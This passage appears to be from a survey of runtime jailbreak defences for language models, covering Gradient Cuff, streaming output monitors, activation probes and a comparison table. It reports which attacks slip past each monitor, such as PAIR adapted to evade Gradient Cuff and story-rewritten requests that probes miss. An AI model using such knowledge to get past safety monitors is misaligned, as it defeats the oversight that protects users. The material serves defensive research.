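A jailbreak prompt rarely works every time. The target may comply with it in seven answers out of ten and refuse in the other three, which a provider can discover by asking repeatedly. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, built a detector on this observation. It has the target answer the prompt $N$ times and looks for stock refusal phrases:

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of refusals}}{N}$$

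If $f(x)$ is below 0.5, the target refuses more often than not, and the detector rejects the prompt. Otherwise it tests how easily the target changes its mind. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. The detector adds the same small random change to every token's list, samples $N$ more answers, and repeats this with $P$ different random changes. It combines the results into an estimate of how steeply the refusal rate varies around the prompt:

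$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is a random direction and $\mu$, set to 0.02, controls the size of the change. Suppose the target complies with a jailbreak prompt in eight answers out of ten, but in only five after one of the changes. The fraction is then −0.3/0.02, or −15. For a recipe request that the target always answers, even after the changes, each fraction is 0. The detector rejects a prompt if the length of $g(x)$ exceeds a threshold, which the provider sets using benign prompts.

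With Llama-2-7B-Chat as the target, Gradient Cuff rejected 88.3% of prompts from six kinds of attack and 2.2% of benign prompts. With Vicuna-7B, it rejected 74.3% of the attacks and 3.4% of benign prompts. Llama Guard 2 rejected 76.0% of the attacks on Llama-2 and 77.3% of those on Vicuna, along with 4.0% of benign prompts. Gradient Cuff's second step mattered more for Vicuna, where counting refusals alone rejected only 29.6% of the attacks.

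That improvement may not come entirely from the steepness of the refusal rate. If a target refuses a prompt 30% of the time, two sets of ten answers will often differ by one or two refusals by chance. Dividing a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 by 0.02 gives 5 or 10, even if the random changes have no effect. The second step would therefore flag many prompts that the target sometimes refuses, and a lower threshold on the refusal rate would also catch these. A fair test would compare the full method with a count of refusals over the same total number of answers.

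With $N$ and $P$ both set to 10, Gradient Cuff needs 110 answers from the target for each prompt that passes the first step, as nearly all benign prompts do. Hu, Chen and Ho report that generating ten times as many answers in parallel took only 1.3 times as long, though this depends on spare capacity. Attackers who know about the detector can also weaken it. When PAIR was adapted to evade the detector, Gradient Cuff rejected 35.6% of its attacks on Vicuna, down from 69.4%. Adapting GCG made almost no difference.

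More recent methods try to measure how likely the target is to refuse without sampling as many answers. SelfGrader uses the target's own grade of the prompt, and others look for signs of refusal in the target's activations.

### Stopping the target partway

A monitor can also read an answer while the target is writing it, and stop the answer when it turns harmful. Ordinary guards do this badly because they are trained on complete answers. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, applied a seven-billion-parameter guard of this kind to partial answers, and it wrongly stopped 37% of the benign answers.

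Li and colleagues trained their own streaming content monitor on labels for individual words. A language model first marked the harmful sentences in about 29,000 answers. Within those sentences, the researchers labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful and the other words harmless. These labels are crude, since "kitchen" counts as harmful if it appears in a sentence about making explosives. During training, the monitor also had to predict whether the complete answer was harmful, which helped it judge whether an unfinished answer would become harmful.

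In use, the monitor reads the prompt and the answer so far, scores each new token, and stops the target after $k$ harmful tokens, where the provider chooses $k$. As $k$ rose from 1 to 10, the share of stopped answers that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from 99% to 91%. With the best settings, the largest version had an F1 score of 97.5, averaged over harmful and benign answers, and the monitor needed on average only the first 18% of an answer's tokens.

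The prompts made this test easier. In the whole dataset, all but 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers were to harmful prompts, so the prompt gave the monitor a lot of information before the answer began. But the monitor did not rely on the prompt alone. More than a third of the benign answers were also to harmful prompts, and a monitor that judged only the prompt would have stopped all of them. The largest version stopped only about 2% of benign answers.

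Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, also scores every token, as safe, unsafe or controversial. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it flags an answer only when two tokens in a row are scored unsafe or controversial, so that one stray score does not end a conversation. The developers labeled tokens using a method that resembles drafting. They cut an answer off after each token, had several other models continue it, and used a full-answer guard to judge the results. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, they treated the last token before the cut as a possible start of the harm.

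The Qwen team found that judging a text by its continuations can overstate the danger, because a language model may write something harmful even after a harmless beginning. So they had another large model confirm that the text so far was already unsafe. A draft-model guard that uses a crude draft model has the same problem but lacks this second check.

Judging partial answers reduces accuracy somewhat. The four-billion-parameter streaming version had an average F1 score of 81.8 on English answers, compared with 83.7 for the version that reads complete ones. In a separate test on 813 answers, the first token it flagged was about 86% of the time within the first sentence that people had marked as unsafe. Detection was harder when the target wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the monitor detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of those cases.

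If the service displays each token immediately, the user sees everything the target wrote before the monitor reacted. At the 18% average, that is 90 tokens of a 500-token answer. Those tokens may contain only an introduction, or they may include the first steps of a recipe. Even when the monitor flags the right sentence, it can do so after the dangerous words in that sentence have appeared.

A service can prevent most of this by holding back a little text. *SentGuard* (2026) checks one sentence while the target writes the next, and displays only sentences that have passed. The user waits about one sentence longer for the answer to start appearing. Harm that builds up over several sentences can still get through, because each sentence may pass before the next makes its purpose clear. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) gives an exact guarantee about which text a service releases, but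 only for narrow rules fixed in advance. Unlike a learned guard, it cannot recognise paraphrases.

Holding text back also gives the service a chance to repair an answer. The Qwen team combined their monitor with a system called CARE, which keeps a 40-token buffer, deletes unsafe text, and has the target model try again up to five times. On disguised harmful prompts, the share of safe answers from a four-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 65% to 96% when WildGuard judged the answers, and from 48% to 86% when a large Qwen model did. The deletions made users wait for an extra 70 tokens on average.

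*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a monitor to predict how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer are, so it can act before the harm appears. *NExT-Guard* (2026) tries to remove the need for token labels. Both read the target model's own answer, so neither relies on a small model failing in the same way as the target.

### Reading the target's activations

As the target reads a prompt, it computes activations that a probe can check for signs of harm before the target writes anything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

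Long prompts caused the biggest problem. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average, so a short harmful request barely changes the average for a long document. If each token in a ten-token harmful request scores +10 and each of 100,000 tokens of ordinary code scores −1, the average is still almost exactly −1. Google's preferred probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which is +10 in this example.

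The table compares the two kinds of probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the same prompts:

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | False alarms on harmless security questions | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed attacks rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
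| Google's preferred probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe did about as well overall as the language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the target model has to compute the activations anyway. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than for either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

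The preferred probe was weakest on the rewritten attacks, missing more than two in five. Gemini 2.5 Pro had turned each request into a story, and another model had confirmed that the story still drew a harmful answer. These misses fit Kirch and colleagues' finding that probes often fail on kinds of jailbreak absent from their training data. Although an attack doesn't have to transfer to another model for a probe to catch it, what the probe learned from old attacks must still apply to new ones.

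In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal that attackers would find harder to remove. They ran a model on pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?", and copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one to see which made the model refuse. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest just after the harmful word and weaker by the end of the prompt. Their detector, SALO, therefore looks for a pattern across the whole prompt, not only at its last token.

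This makes GCG much less effective. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations for a word cannot depend on anything after it. A GCG string at the end of a request can change the model's final decision, but it cannot change the activations already computed for the request. SALO detected more than 85% of GCG prompts without training on any. This reasoning doesn't apply to text placed before the request, as in AutoDAN's stories, but SALO still detected more than 97% of AutoDAN prompts. The threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of XSTest's harmless questions, which are unusually difficult but realistic.

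In some tests, activations at the prompt's last token are enough to detect most harmful prompts. In *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But*, Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on these activations from Mistral 7B. It caught 87% of harmful prompts from WildJailbreak's test set, compared with 56% for Llama Guard, and wrongly flagged about 1% of general-knowledge questions. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on other WildJailbreak prompts. Mistral itself correctly classified 84% of the harmful prompts when asked, yet about half of its answers to such prompts were unsafe. Activations on the prompt are therefore better evidence of what the user wants than of how the target model will respond.

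A classifier can also read the target model's activations while the target writes, which gives it evidence closer to the actual answer. *AERIC* (2026) does this with 387 trainable parameters, which predict whether harmful text is about to begin. It increased the response time of an eight-billion-parameter target by 2.3%, while the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate monitor, increased it by 79.4%. The gap would be smaller for a much larger target, because the separate monitor would add a smaller share of the total work. On a set of conversations where the harm is implicit, AERIC had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.68, so both often scored a harmful reply as less harmful than a safe one.

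Any method that reads activations needs access to the target model's internals, so a company that uses a model through another firm's service cannot add one. The provider also has to train a new probe for each new target. A draft-model guard does not need access to the target's internals, and it would keep working unchanged after the target was updated, as long as attacks on the new model still produced unsafe drafts.

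### How the methods compare

All of these methods let some attacks through, and the user may then receive a complete harmful answer. The exposure column therefore covers only attacks that the method catches. The figures come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Method | Whose behaviour it observes | Extra computation | Delay for a harmless prompt | Harmful text the user may see | Dependence on transfer |
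|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-model guard | A small model's answers | 20 drafts, each read by a guard | About a second in the published test | None | Complete |
| LLM Self Defense | The target's finished answer | One more reading of the answer | The whole answer, then the check | None if the service waits for the check | None |
| Backtranslation | The target's answer, and its reaction to the guessed request | A guessed request and a second response | The whole answer, then the check | None if the service waits for the check | None |
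| Answer-Then-Check | The target's plan for its answer | About 300 to 360 extra tokens on a maths problem | Time to write the plan and analysis | None if the service hides the plan | None |
| Gradient Cuff | The target's refusals | Up to 110 answers from the target | Time to sample the answers, mostly in parallel | None | None |
| Streaming monitor | The target's answer so far | A second model running alongside | Small, or about a sentence with a buffer | The start of the answer, or less with a buffer | None |
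| Probe on the prompt | The target's activations as it reads | Almost none | Almost none | None | None between models, but it must generalise to new attacks |
| Probe on the answer | The target's activations as it writes | Almost none | About 2% for AERIC | The start of the answer, or less with a buffer | None between models, but it must generalise to new attacks |
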